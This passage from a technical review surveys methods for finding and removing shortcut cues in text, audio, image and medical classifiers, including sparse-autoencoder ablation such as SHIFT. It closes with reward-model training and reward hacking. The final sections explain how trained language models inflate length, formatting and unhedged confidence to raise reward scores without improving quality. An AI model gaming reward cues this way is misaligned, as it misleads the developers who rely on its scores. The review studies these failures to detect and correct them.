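To find out which patterns the models used, Ravuru and Srivastava asked GPT-4o to rewrite examples to remove each pattern without changing the correct label. Code checked that the pattern was gone, and a different language model checked the label. They counted a pattern as confirmed if removing it lowered the probability of its label by more than three percentage points on average and the change was statistically significant. They confirmed nine of the ten patterns for BERT and six for RoBERTa. The table shows five of them.

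| Pattern | Label it predicts | Odds ratio | Average change after removal | Confirmed for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sentences share more than two words | Entailment | 3.5 | −15.0 points | Both |
| Second sentence is over 1.5 times as long as the first | Neutral | 3.3 | −11.1 points | Both |
| Negation word in the second sentence | Contradiction | 2.9 | −7.9 points | Both |
| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in the first, "no" or "none" in the second | Contradiction | 5.4 | −6.8 points | BERT |
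| "Always", "all" or "every" in the first, "never", "none" or "no" in the second | Contradiction | 10.0 | −7.4 points | Neither |

The last pattern had the highest odds ratio of all ten, and Ravuru and Srivastava use it to show that a model doesn't necessarily rely on a strong correlation in the data. That is true in general, but this pattern is a poor example because removing it lowered the probability about as much as removing negation words did. The result wasn't significant because the test had only 27 pairs of original and rewritten examples, and the researchers estimated that it had about a one in three chance of detecting an effect of that size. The evidence that RoBERTa ignores the fourth pattern is better, since that test had 78 pairs and found almost no change.

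A human reviewer checked 100 accepted rewrites and found that 94 kept the correct label and 98 had lost the pattern. But to reduce the number of shared words, GPT-4o may replace a plain word with a rarer one, which makes the entailment harder to recognise. Some of the 15-point drop could come from this, and testing rewrites that change as many words but keep the pattern would show how much. When an example contained several patterns, the researchers also removed them together, so a pattern's measured effect may include the effects of others.

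They ran the same procedure on film reviews, where the patterns were lists of words such as "excellent" and "terrible". None of the 13 patterns they could test had a significant effect. The test shows that BERT didn't depend on those particular lists, though it may still use such words. A rewritten negative review still has to be negative, so it contains other negative wording that the model can use instead.

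In a collection of online comments that people had labelled as toxic or not, the test confirmed all ten patterns for both models. Six of the patterns contained words for race, religion or sexual orientation, and removing such patterns lowered the predicted probability of toxicity by more than 40 percentage points. GPT-4o had proposed them without seeing the collection's identity labels. This is the strongest evidence that the method can find a cue without anyone naming it first.

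But the pattern with the largest effect, about 67 points, was the use of words like "idiot" and "stupid". An insult is a good reason to call a comment toxic, so people still have to judge which confirmed patterns are unintended evidence. The procedure also can't find a cue that nobody can write as a short line of code, such as a topic or a writing style.

### Patterns in preference data

Ravuru and Srivastava also searched RewardBench2, a benchmark for reward models, which score answers to a prompt. The benchmark labels better answers "chosen" and worse ones "rejected". In the Focus part, answers of more than 300 words were much more likely to be rejected (odds ratio 6.4), as were answers with more than three bullet points (odds ratio 6.1). In the mathematics part, the phrase "let me help you solve this step by step" had an odds ratio of 22.7 for chosen answers.

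The researchers say these results recover known biases of reward models, but they tested no reward model, so they found only associations in the data. A reward model that simply favoured long answers would do badly on Focus. Some of the patterns are legitimate. The strongest was refusing a request for personal information, which had an odds ratio of 161 for chosen answers and may well have been the right answer. Others are accidents, such as the names of the Harry Potter houses, which had an odds ratio of 3.6 for chosen answers in another part of the benchmark.

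None of the 95 candidate patterns passed in the part that tests whether answers follow precise instructions. Ravuru and Srivastava point out that the data may contain no surface cue, or it may contain one that their patterns couldn't express.

### Describing what a sound classifier listens to

A line of code can't easily describe a sound, so Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, use language models that accept audio. They divide a recording into tenth-of-a-second pieces, silence different combinations, and measure how the classifier's output changes. They then silence all but the most important tenth of the recording.

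Six audio-language models then describe what remains. For each of the six, a text model reads the descriptions of 30 recordings from one class and summarises them as five concepts, such as "siren wail". The researchers keep a concept if it appears in the summaries for at least three of the six audio models. A person can then read a few words per class instead of listening to hundreds of clips.

They tested this on recordings of applause, dogs, birds, cars and liquids. For each class, they trained one classifier on recordings that also contained a second sound and another on recordings without it. They concluded that the first classifier had learned a shortcut if it did significantly worse when the second sound was missing. Each score below is the average of the share of recordings of the class that the classifier recognised and the share of other recordings that it correctly rejected.

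| Class and second sound | Score with second sound | Score without it | Concepts found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applause, laughter | 0.94 | 0.87 | Laughter, applause |
| Car, male speech | 0.90 | 0.77 | Male speech, car engine |
| Liquid, female speech | 0.85 | 0.58 | Speaking, water splashing |
| Bird, wind | 0.89 | 0.71 | Bird chirping, continuous sound |
| Dog, clock | 0.79 | 0.80 | Dog barking, sneezing, grunting, whimpering |

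The classifiers learned four of the five shortcuts, and the method clearly named three of them. It described the fourth, wind, only as a "continuous sound". Only one of the six audio models identified wind, and the method required three to agree, so it discarded the right answer. The dog classifier had not learned the fifth shortcut, the clock, and no clock appeared among its concepts.

Bolaños and colleagues report no false alarms, but they defined success generously for a classifier without a shortcut, requiring only that the correct sound be among the concepts. The concepts for the clean applause classifier were "beep", "applause", "crowd noise" and "explosion", and more of the audio models produced the label "beep" than "applause". The researchers traced the beep to music that the silencing had cut short, and the explosion to applause that the audio models had mislabeled. An auditor who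 didn't know that the classifier was clean could have spent a long time investigating the beep.

The comparison with clean classifiers is also weaker than it looks. Laughter didn't appear among the clean applause classifier's concepts, but its recordings contained no laughter. A better control would be to explain the clean classifier's decisions on recordings that contain laughter, as the watermark experiment did with pictures. The dog and clock pair is the only similar comparison.

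### Removing one patch at a time

An auditor can check an image model for misleading cues without naming them in advance, by marking where the object is and testing whether the model relies on anything else in the picture. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (Kang, Anzaku and colleagues, 2026) does this for vision transformers, which divide a picture into small patches, typically 196, and process each one as a "token".

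The method removes one image patch (one token) at a time and records how much the model's confidence in the correct class falls. A vision transformer can process the remaining 195 tokens without a replacement. Most other networks need something in place of the removed patch, such as a grey square, which may itself affect the output.

If z_k is the fall in confidence after removing token k, the method compares the tokens outside a box around the object with those inside it:

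A-TSI = (average z_k outside the box) / (average z_k inside the box)

M-TSI = (largest z_k outside the box) / (largest z_k inside the box).

A value above 1 means that the surroundings matter more than the object. Suppose the box contains 96 tokens, each with an influence of 0.002. Of the 100 tokens outside it, one covers a watermark and has an influence of 0.05, and the other 99 have none. The average influence outside the box is 0.0005, so A-TSI is 0.0005/0.002 = 0.25 and the model seems to rely on the object. M-TSI is 0.05/0.002 = 25, which reveals the watermark's influence.

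Kang and colleagues applied the method to ImageNet and to the classification of invasive breast masses. On ImageNet, they found that models of the same design relied on the surroundings to very different degrees depending on their training. For some classes, several models relied strongly on areas outside the box in many pictures, often because of watermarks or backgrounds.

The method does not require a label for the cue, but it does require a box around the object in every picture. It assumes that everything outside the box is suspicious and everything inside is legitimate, so it would miss a watermark printed across the object. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption also fails when a picture has a wrong label, a second relevant object, or a very small object of interest.

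Removing tokens one at a time can also hide a cue. If a watermark covers four tokens and the model can recognise it from any three, removing one will hardly change the output. A blur over the whole background would be even harder to detect this way. Because removing a token can raise the model's confidence, the average inside the box can also be close to zero or negative, which makes the ratio meaningless.

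### A cue missing from the test picture

A model can also make a mistake because a cue is absent. No analysis of the test picture alone can highlight a missing tag, so in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) trace a prediction back to parts of the training pictures.

They first measure how training on one picture affects the error on another. Let g_train and g_test be the gradients of the model's error on a training picture and on the test picture, with respect to the network's weights. A small training step of size η on the training picture changes the test error by about −η g_test · g_train. They use the cosine of the angle between the gradients:

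S = (g_test · g_train) / (‖g_test‖ ‖g_train‖).

If S is positive, more training on that picture would reduce the test error, and if S is negative, it would increase the error. For example, gradients of (3, 4) and (4, 3) give S = 24/25 = 0.96, so the training picture is very helpful. The method then calculates how S would change if each pixel of the training picture changed slightly. The result is a heat map of the training picture that applies to one test picture.

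Bacha and George tested these maps on 1,000 pairs of a test picture and a helpful picture that the network had not trained on. They kept the highest-scoring 20% of pixels in each helpful picture, replaced the rest with an average colour, and trained the network on the result for one step. The error on the test picture fell by 0.08 on average. When they kept a random 20% of pixels instead, the error rose by 0.08. The maps therefore identify pixels that affect what the network learns about the test picture.

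They then trained a network to distinguish sheep from cows, with a red square in the corner of the sheep pictures. The test pictures had no square, and the network often classified sheep as cows. For one such mistake, Grad-CAM highlighted the sheep, which gave no clue to the cause. The training pictures that most influenced this prediction were sheep with red squares, and their Grad-CAM maps highlighted the squares.

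Adebayo and colleagues advised auditors to rank training examples for a test picture that contains the suspected cue. The red-square experiment suggests that a picture without the cue can work too, if the model gets it wrong and the explanation marks the relevant part of the training picture. But Bacha and George knew about the square and didn't test whether other people would notice it. A red square also stands out in any picture, so a map might highlight it even if the network ignored it. As evidence against this, when Bacha and George added the square to more of the training pictures, the network relied on it more and the maps gave it more importance.

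The method also requires access to the training data, and anyone with that access could look through the sheep pictures. A person would quickly notice a red square that appears in most of them. Tracing predictions would save more work in a collection of millions of pictures where only a few hundred have the cue.

### Correcting a model without labels for the cue

Finding a cue is more useful if developers can then reduce the model's reliance on it. Kirichenko and colleagues' last-layer retraining needs data in which the cue is balanced, so developers normally need to know which examples contain it. Ravuru and Srivastava used their confirmed patterns to sort the examples automatically.

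For toxic comments, the researchers measured worst-group accuracy, with groups such as non-toxic comments that mention a particular religion. Last-layer retraining with the automatic patterns raised BERT's accuracy on this measure from 59.0% to 71.8%. Kirichenko and colleagues had reached 70.1% with hand-labelled groups. The rewriting test contributed little to this gain. When the researchers also included the one pattern that had failed a stricter version of the test, BERT still reached 70.7%, and the difference was smaller than the variation between training runs.

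The same correction, last-layer retraining, did not work on the sentence pairs. Ravuru and Srivastava measured success there on HANS, a test set in which shared words often point to the wrong answer. Before correction, BERT's accuracy on HANS was 52.4%, barely better than guessing. Retraining lowered its accuracy on ordinary sentence pairs by 3.4 points without making it more robust. The best method for sentence pairs, a form of product of experts, trains the main model alongside a simple one that uses only the unwanted patterns, which pushes the main model to learn other patterns. It raised accuracy on HANS to 65.0%, but on toxic comments its accuracy was only 64.7% for the group it classified least accurately.

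Retraining a model with more weight on the examples it initially got wrong does not require knowing what the cue is. On HANS, this method raised BERT's accuracy by 5.8 points but lowered RoBERTa's by 2.0. A developer could not have predicted RoBERTa's drop from the BERT result.

Choosing a correction therefore requires a test in which the cue no longer helps. The researchers used HANS for the sentence pairs and hand-added identity labels for the toxic comments. Their automatic patterns replaced those labels in the retraining, but they still used the labels for the final measurement.

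## Removing internal features to test and change what a model uses

Researchers can test whether a model relies on a cue by editing the input, such as by rewriting a sentence or pasting a tag onto a scan, but some cues, like the patient's sex in a chest X-ray, can't be edited on their own. In ablation, a researcher instead sets a feature inside the model to zero or to its average, runs the rest of the network as usual, and records how the output changes. If the feature represents only the patient's sex, a changed output shows that the model relies on sex.

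In the small pneumonia network from the discussion of probes, r₁ encoded the shadow and r₂ encoded the technician's mark, each as +1 or −1, and the score was 3r₁. Setting r₂ to zero doesn't change that score. If the score were 3r₁ + 2r₂, the same ablation would change every score by 2. Ablation can therefore show whether a network uses a feature or only encodes it.

The value used to replace a removed feature can change the result of the test. Suppose r₂ is 6 with the mark and 4 without it, equally often, and the score is 3r₁ + r₂ − 5. The mark moves the score by 2 but never changes its sign. Setting r₂ to its average of 5 leaves 3r₁, the shadow's contribution. Setting it to zero leaves 3r₁ − 5, which is negative for every scan, so the network classifies every patient as healthy. The mark would then seem to decide every diagnosis, but the result comes from giving r₂ a value that never occurs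 in use.

### Sparse autoencoders

Single units in a network often respond to several unrelated things, so ablating one can remove several cues at once. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a representation as a few active features out of many, in the hope that each feature stands for one thing. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, trained a set of them on Pythia-70M, a very small language model. Each one splits a representation x into

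x = Σ f_i v_i + b + ε.

Here v_i is the direction of feature i, f_i is how active the feature is, b is a constant, and ε is the part that the autoencoder fails to reproduce. These autoencoders have 64 times as many features as the representation has numbers. Training minimises

L = ‖x̂ − x‖₂ + λ‖f‖₁,

where x̂ is the reconstruction, which is x without the error ε. The first term is the size of the error. The second adds up the activations of all the features and multiplies the sum by λ, which was 0.1. For example, a reconstruction with an error of 0.5 and two features with activations of 2 and 3 has a loss of 0.5 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.0. A closer reconstruction, with an error of 0.2 but ten features at 1 each, has a loss of 1.2. The penalty therefore favours the rougher description with fewer features.

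Nobody chooses the features in advance. People work out afterwards what each one responds to.

### SHIFT on biographies

Marks and colleagues used these features in SHIFT, a method for removing a classifier's reliance on unintended evidence. They tested it on Bias in Bios, a dataset of short professional biographies. The classifier had to tell professors from nurses, but its training set contained only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted the profession perfectly.

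The first step was to train the classifier, a weighted sum that predicted a person's profession from Pythia's representations of their biography. These representations were taken at the end of the second-to-last layer and averaged over all the words.

Next they looked for the features that caused its output. The effect of feature a on biography x is

IE = m(x with a set to 0) − m(x),

where m is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. A positive effect means that the classifier does worse without the feature. Computing this exactly requires a separate run for every feature, so Marks and colleagues estimated it from gradients.

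The simplest estimate multiplies the gradient by the change in the feature. If m were a² and a were 3, setting a to zero would change m by −9, but this estimate would give 6 × (−3) = −18. Marks and colleagues instead used the average gradient at ten points between zero and the actual value, which makes the estimate in this example −8.1. The search left 67 features with a large enough effect.

They then judged each feature by reading the passages of general text in which it was most active and the words whose probabilities changed most when they ablated it. For example, they kept a feature that responded to words about nursing but rejected one that responded to female words in biographies of women and made words like "husband" and "née" more likely. They rejected 55 of the 67 features and set them to zero. As an optional last step, they refitted the weighted sum on the same male professors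 and female nurses.

The table gives the results on a set with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. The gender column shows how often the output matches the person's gender if "nurse" counts as "woman", so 50% means no link. The last column shows the lowest accuracy among the four groups.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
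| Concept bottleneck | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| SHIFT, no retraining | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT, with retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 neurons ablated, chosen with gender labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| 55 features ablated, chosen with gender labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The concept bottleneck is an alternative method in which the classifier receives only measures of how similar a biography's representation is to those of 20 keywords, such as "hospital" and "tenure". Marks and colleagues also planned to run SHIFT on individual neurons, but they gave up because they could interpret almost none of the neurons.

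From the first two columns, we can calculate each classifier's accuracy on people who fit the training pattern (a) and on male nurses and female professors, who break it (b). The profession score is (a + b)/2. The gender score is (a + 1 − b)/2, because for people who break the pattern, the output matches gender only when the profession is wrong. This gives a = 99% and b = 25% for the original classifier, and a = 95% and b = 91% after SHIFT with retraining.

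The same arithmetic casts doubt on the 62.9% in the table's last column for the 55 features chosen with gender labels. For that row, a is about 93% and b is about 84%. With four groups of equal size, neither pair could contain a group at 62.9%, because the other group in the pair would have to be above 100%. SHIFT's apparent lead over that row in the last column may therefore be due to an error in the table.

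### Where the separation comes from

Most repairs, such as last-layer retraining on balanced data, need some examples in which the two cues disagree. SHIFT chose its features without any examples of male nurses. Its causal search only identifies which features affect the classifier, and a person then decides whether each one is relevant to the task. A pronoun feature, for example, is not relevant to classifying professions, even if it predicts them well.

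The information that separates gender from profession comes partly from the person's understanding of the task and partly from the general text on which Marks and colleagues trained the autoencoders and inspected the features. That text presumably mentions many women who aren't nurses, so the autoencoders can learn separate features for female words and nursing words. The text needs no labels, so it is much easier to get than a balanced set of biographies.

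Marks and colleagues say SHIFT works even when its user doesn't know the unintended signal in advance. Their experiment doesn't really test that, because they built the training set around gender and also judged the features. A fairer test would ask people who don't know what is wrong with the data to judge the 67 features.

### A task that pronouns can solve

A post on the Alignment Forum, *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, argues that the biographies are too easy a test. Of the 55 rejected features, 10 are in the embedding layer, which represents each word before the model uses any context. Ablating only those 10 gave a profession accuracy of 85.6% and a worst-group accuracy of 72.3%, close to the 88.5% and 76.0% from ablating all 55. Ablating only the other 45 gave 84% and 58.5%.

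The post then reports an even simpler repair, which uses no autoencoder. Deleting pronouns and gendered titles from the biographies and training an ordinary classifier on an early layer of Pythia gave 93.7%, with 89.2% for the worst group, about the same as SHIFT with retraining. The same method gave only 86.5% on the layer that Marks and colleagues had used.

The post concludes that the dataset is a poor test and explicitly doesn't call SHIFT a bad method, which seems fair. Deleting pronouns requires knowing that gender is the problem, and someone might learn that by using SHIFT. But once they know, deleting pronouns works just as well as SHIFT, so the experiment gives no reason to use autoencoders. A better test would use a cue that no list of words captures. The post suggests improving a probe that detects deception, or removing irrelevant features from reward models.

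It also calls for comparisons with plain linear probes, which the 2024 experiment lacks. An auditor could fit a probe for gender and remove its direction from the representation. This would fail badly on the training biographies, where gender and profession have identical labels, because the gender probe would be the same as the profession classifier. The auditor would need other text with gender labels. If such text is available, SHIFT needs to outperform the probe.

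### Whether the features capture the cue

SHIFT can remove only what the autoencoder has turned into features. In Pythia, the remaining error ε made up 1% to 15% of the variance of the representations. That could be enough to contain an important cue, because Lampinen and colleagues found that their hard property could determine a network's answers while explaining only about 5% of a layer's variance.

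Marks and colleagues include the errors in their search for causes, so an auditor can at least see when something uninterpreted matters. In a separate test, the model had to choose between verb forms such as "is" and "are", and removing the errors from its main stream of representations severely disrupted its performance. The conference version, *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2025), repeats this test on the larger Gemma-2-2B. About 500 features and error terms explained most of that model's performance on the task, whereas it took about 50,000 neurons to explain half of it.

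For the biographies, the gender score fell to 54% before any retraining, so the autoencoders clearly captured most of the cue. But gender is an easy case because English marks it with some of its most common words, which an autoencoder trained on general text is almost certain to capture.

A rarer cue may have no feature of its own, or a feature that works only in some kinds of text. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) collect evidence that the features an autoencoder finds depend on its training data. For example, Kissane and colleagues found that a feature for refusing requests, learned from chat data, failed to generalise to web text, although the underlying model was the same. Lee and colleagues conclude that interventions on such features aren't yet reliable enough for debugging. They ran no new experiments, and one failed feature doesn't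 show how common the problem is. Still, anyone repairing a classifier of hospital notes should check that the autoencoder was trained on hospital notes.

A feature that encodes a cue may also encode other things. *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks* (2025) examines this for single neurons in convolutional networks and vision transformers. It introduces the neuron spurious score, which measures how strongly a neuron depends on a spurious feature. Spurious features were only partly separated from other features, and the degree of separation varied between architectures. The study concludes that the assumptions behind existing methods for mitigating shortcuts are incomplete.

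Ablation can have unintended effects when neurons only partly separate the shadow from the mark. Suppose one neuron computes shadow + mark, another computes shadow − mark, and the score is twice the first plus the second, which equals 3 × shadow + mark. Ablating the first neuron, which seems to be the source of the mark's influence, leaves shadow − mark. This removes two-thirds of the shadow's influence and makes the mark count against pneumonia as strongly as it used to count for it. An ideal autoencoder would recover the shadow and the mark as separate features, so ablating the mark would leave 3 × shadow.

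*Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (Shan and Mueller, 2025) tested whether ablating autoencoder features could remove demographic stereotypes from Gemma-2-9B without harming its ability to recognise demographic groups. Ablating features chosen by their effect on the output reduced stereotypes about race, gender and professions, and the model still recognised names. For stereotypes about education, features chosen by correlation worked better. A developer who tried only one way of choosing features could wrongly conclude that a stereotype can't be removed.

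### Whether people read the features correctly

SHIFT relies on a person to interpret each feature correctly. Marks and colleagues asked machine-learning researchers to rate the interpretability of features and neurons from 0 to 100. Among those that mattered for the biographies, features averaged 81.5 and neurons 36.0. A high rating shows only that people felt they understood a feature. Marks and colleagues noticed that raters often named a feature's topic, such as politics, and overlooked its grammar, such as plural nouns.

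In the results table, removing the 55 features that people rejected after reading them gave the same profession accuracy, 88.5%, as removing 55 features chosen with gender labels. For this task, choosing features by reading them worked about as well as using gender labels.

Lee and colleagues describe how people can misinterpret a neuron. Suppose that in some collection of text all doctors are men and all men are doctors. A neuron active for every doctor is also active for every man, and nobody can tell from that text which of the two it represents. SHIFT reduces this risk by showing people where the feature is active in general text, but general text also contains strong stereotypes.

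Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, replaced the person with a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and turned SHIFT into a score for autoencoders:

S = (A_abl − A_base) / (A_oracle − A_base).

A_base is the biased classifier's accuracy on balanced data, A_abl is its accuracy after ablation, and A_oracle is the accuracy of a classifier trained directly on the intended label. The original experiment would score (88.5 − 61.9)/(93.0 − 61.9) = 0.86, so ablation alone closed 86% of the gap between A_base and A_oracle.

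The language model's ratings agreed only moderately with human ratings. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement was 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession, after Karvonen and colleagues had adjusted the model's instructions. The model often rated a feature as unrelated to a concept when the two were related. Benchmark scores with and without the model's ratings had a correlation of 0.81, so these errors hardly affected the benchmark. The score therefore depends mostly on the autoencoder and on how researchers rank its features, and gives little evidence about whether people interpret features correctly.

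The test separates good autoencoders from bad ones. Two newer designs beat the standard one, and they did best with roughly 20 to 100 features active at a time. With a better design, one autoencoder was enough, whereas Marks and colleagues had used many. Karvonen and colleagues also devised a test of side effects, in which they ablate the features for one class, such as a profession, and check that only the probe for that class gets worse. They weren't trying to improve on other ways of removing a concept, so a high score doesn't show that an autoencoder beats a probe.

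### Whether the ablated network still works normally

Zero is a more natural replacement value for an autoencoder feature than for a neuron, because most features are zero most of the time. But setting 55 features to zero together can still put the network in a state that never otherwise occurs, such as having every feature for female words off while it processes a text full of "she".

Accuracy after ablation and before retraining gives a rough idea of the damage. On people who fit the gender pattern (female nurses and male professors), it fell from 99% to about 92%. This drop reflects the loss of extra help from gender rather than damage, since a classifier trained on balanced data also scores about 92% on them. On male nurses and female professors, the ablated classifier reached about 84%, compared with 94% for the one trained on balanced data. Some of this gap may come from gender information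 that survived the ablation, and some from the ablation putting the model in an unfamiliar state. Retraining closed most of the gap, which fits either explanation.

Language models that write text may be harder to ablate cleanly than this classifier, which only computes a weighted average. Lee and colleagues cite work by Tan and colleagues on steering, which pushes a model's activations in a chosen direction. Steering's effect varied widely between inputs, and for some inputs it failed or had unintended consequences.

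### Repairs for medical images

Dermatologists' photographs often show a band-aid next to a harmless mole and seldom next to a melanoma, so a classifier can learn to treat a band-aid as a sign that a mole is harmless. Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, address such cases with Reveal2Revise, a framework with four steps: find a suspicious cue, build a model of it, change the classifier so that it stops using the cue, and test the classifier again.

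To find a cue, the method looks for images with unusual explanations, or for unusual concepts inside the network, and shows them to experts. A few images with the cue are then enough to train a concept vector h. If a(x) is the network's representation of image x, the bias score is

s = h · a(x).

A person checks the highest-scoring images and corrects their labels, the method retrains h on the corrected labels, and the cycle repeats. Finally, the method applies relevance propagation to s instead of the diagnosis to outline the band-aid in each image. The repair step can use both the labels and the outlines, so experts have much less to mark by hand.

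The human check matters because concept vectors pick up correlated cues. If h partly points towards harmless moles, some of the top images will have no band-aid, and a person will see that. Pahde and colleagues also warn that distractors in the data can distort such a vector, and discuss a replacement that isn't optimized to separate the two sets of images. Another difficulty is that an artifact can cover part of the lesion, so masking the artifact hides medical evidence. A network may also represent the colours of a melanoma together with natural skin tone.

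Pahde and colleagues report finding and reducing reliance on both planted and naturally occurring artifacts. They worked with skin photographs, images of the digestive tract, chest X-rays and heart recordings, and with three types of network.

In a 2026 conference paper, *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders*, Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues presented a simpler repair. They train a sparse autoencoder on a network's second-to-last layer and use a small set of labelled images to measure how strongly each feature correlates with the cue. They then set the 1% of features that correlate most strongly to zero, convert the rest back into a representation, and pass it to the original, unchanged classifier.

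The experiments used Waterbirds and ISIC, a collection of skin photographs in which half of the benign images and 0.5% of the malignant ones show coloured bandages. The networks were AlexNet and the newer ResNet50. The table compares the method's worst-group accuracy with that of last-layer retraining, using 25 or 200 labelled images from each combination of class and cue.

| Data and network | Original | Autoencoder, 25 | Last layer, 25 | Autoencoder, 200 | Last layer, 200 |
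|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISIC, ResNet50 | 33.5% | 74.9% | 20.6% | 74.8% | 73.0% |
| ISIC, AlexNet | 38.6% | 52.8% | 47.0% | 58.9% | 66.1% |
| Waterbirds, ResNet50 | 67.9% | 83.3% | 78.4% | 83.6% | 83.4% |
| Waterbirds, AlexNet | 20.2% | 41.2% | 58.4% | 50.3% | 57.0% |

With few labels, ablation did better than last-layer retraining in three of the four cases, by the largest margin for bandages in ResNet50. With 200 labels per group, retraining matched ablation on ResNet50 and beat it on AlexNet. Each test group had only 100 images, so an accuracy of 75% has a standard error of about 4 points, and the small differences could be due to chance.

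The method also worked when all the labelled images came from one class. With 25 benign images with bandages and 25 without, the worst-group accuracy for ResNet50 was 74.3%, almost the same as with all four groups. Using a single class is a sensible way to choose features because, if every image is benign, a feature for malignancy can't correlate with bandages merely because the diagnosis does.

### What a successful repair proves

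If ablating some features removes a model's dependence on a cue, that dependence must have passed through those features. This is stronger evidence than a probe or a heat map gives, but it doesn't show that the features were the only route or that they represent only the cue. For ResNet50 on Waterbirds, accuracy rose sharply as Ahsan and colleagues ablated the first features, then stayed level until they had ablated more than 70% of them, so the improvement doesn't show which features made up the shortcut. In the biographies, ablating either the 10 embedding features or the other 45 was enough to produce most of the improvement, probably because the model computes the later features from the earlier ones.

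People can also repair a model while misunderstanding it. Suppose an auditor thinks a network relies on brightness in the corner of a scan, but it actually relies on a white hospital tag there. Ablating the features that respond to bright corners may remove the tag's influence and improve accuracy as predicted. The auditor will discover the mistake only when a hospital uses a black tag.

A repair can raise worst-group accuracy even if it makes the classifier useless. The original biography classifier was right 24.4% of the time for its worst group, while random guessing would score 50%. A successful repair must therefore also keep accuracy high in the other groups. The AlexNet repair on Waterbirds with 25 labels per group was only a partial success. It raised average accuracy from 66.8% to 70.5%, but worst-group accuracy was still below 50%.

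When a classifier is retrained on balanced data after an ablation, an improvement is weaker evidence that the right features were removed, because balanced data trains the classifier to ignore the cue either way. SHIFT's retraining step is more informative because it used only male professors and female nurses. Gender predicted the label as well as profession did in that data, so the improvement must have depended on the ablation.

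A failed repair is also ambiguous, because the diagnosis may be wrong, or the network may store the cue in several places and the auditor may have found only one. Ablating the same number of other features with a similar effect on the output would help show whether the result is specific to the selected features.

Marks and colleagues used SHIFT to choose which features to remove without any examples of male nurses or female professors, but they needed examples of both to find out that it had worked. A developer without such examples can still ablate every feature that looks irrelevant, but can't measure how much of the shortcut remains.

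## Human ratings as evidence, and checks on reward models

Unlike the biographies in the professor-and-nurse experiment, pairs of chatbot answers have no correct label for which is better, so developers ask people to choose between them and train a reward model to predict the choices. Anything that sways those choices, such as an answer's length or tone, becomes a cue for the reward model. A language model trained on the reward model's scores can learn to produce more of that cue, whether or not its answers improve.

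### From pairs of answers to a score

Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model. They keep its layers, which turn a prompt x and an answer y into a representation h, and add a reward head, usually a weighted sum of the numbers in h, that gives a single score r(x, y). The standard training method, as Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, assumes that people's choice between answers A and B depends only on the difference between their scores:

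P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)).

This is the Bradley-Terry model, and σ again converts any number into a probability. Training minimises the average of −log P for the answers people chose.

Suppose the longer answer wins 65% of the pairs, and length is the only cue the reward model can use. It then has one number to learn, the gap g between the scores of a longer and a shorter answer. The loss is

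L(g) = −0.65 log σ(g) − 0.35 log(1 − σ(g)),

which is lowest when σ(g) = 0.65. The fitted gap is therefore g = ln(0.65/0.35) ≈ 0.62. Collecting a million more pairs from the same people would give the same gap, only more precisely.

The loss depends only on differences between the scores of answers to the same prompt. Adding 5 to the score of every answer to one prompt doesn't change the loss, so the method gives no basis for comparing scores across prompts.

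### From a score to a language model

The next step is to train a language model to give answers that score well, while a penalty keeps it close to the model it started from. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, write the objective as

average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π, π_ref),

where π is the model in training, π_ref is the starting model, and KL measures how far apart their probabilities are. The best possible π multiplies the starting probability of each answer by exp(r/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1.

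In the length example, suppose the starting model gives a long and a short answer equally often. After training, the odds of a long answer are exp(0.62/β) to 1. With β = 1, the trained model gives the long answer 65% of the time, as often as people chose it. With β = 0.5, the figure is 78%, and with β = 0.1, it is 99.8%. A mild preference among raters can thus become near-uniform behavior in the model, much as the photo-tagging model turned a two-thirds majority of nurses into a tag for every photograph.

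The scale of the scores matters for the same reason. Doubling every score leaves the rankings unchanged but has the same effect on training as halving β. A benchmark that only counts how often the better answer scores higher can't detect this change.

In practice, developers approximate the best policy π. One common method is GRPO, in which the model writes several answers to each prompt and training makes those that score above average more likely. A simpler alternative is best-of-N selection, which generates N answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Either can lead to reward hacking, in which scores rise without a matching improvement in what the developers wanted.

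### Four cues that sway reward models

Formatting is the easiest cue to isolate, because the same words can appear with or without headings, lists and bold type. RM-Bench, a benchmark for reward models, pairs correct answers with incorrect ones in different styles. The correct answer is better formatted in the Easy part, the two are formatted alike in Normal, and the incorrect answer is better formatted in Hard. A reward model that ignored formatting should do about equally well on all three. *SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that one open model, Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-RM, scored 91.9% on Easy, 73.8% on Normal and 33.9% on Hard.

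Training a language model on a reward model's scores can also make its answers longer with little gain in quality. In *BiasReducer*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) trained the small model Qwen3-4B with an open reward model. Qwen3-4B's average answer grew from 274 to 331 words, while its quality, as judged by another language model, rose only from 4.24 to 4.29 out of 10.

The direction of the length effect can vary. Yang and colleagues found that standard reward models gave lower scores to longer solutions to mathematics problems. However, they averaged scores over different problems, and the Bradley-Terry loss doesn't make scores comparable across problems. Harder problems may have both longer solutions and lower scores.

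Confidence is a cue because reward models tend to give lower scores to answers that hedge, according to published results collected by Lamparth and colleagues. A phrase such as "I'm not certain" can lower an answer's score even when the doubt is justified.

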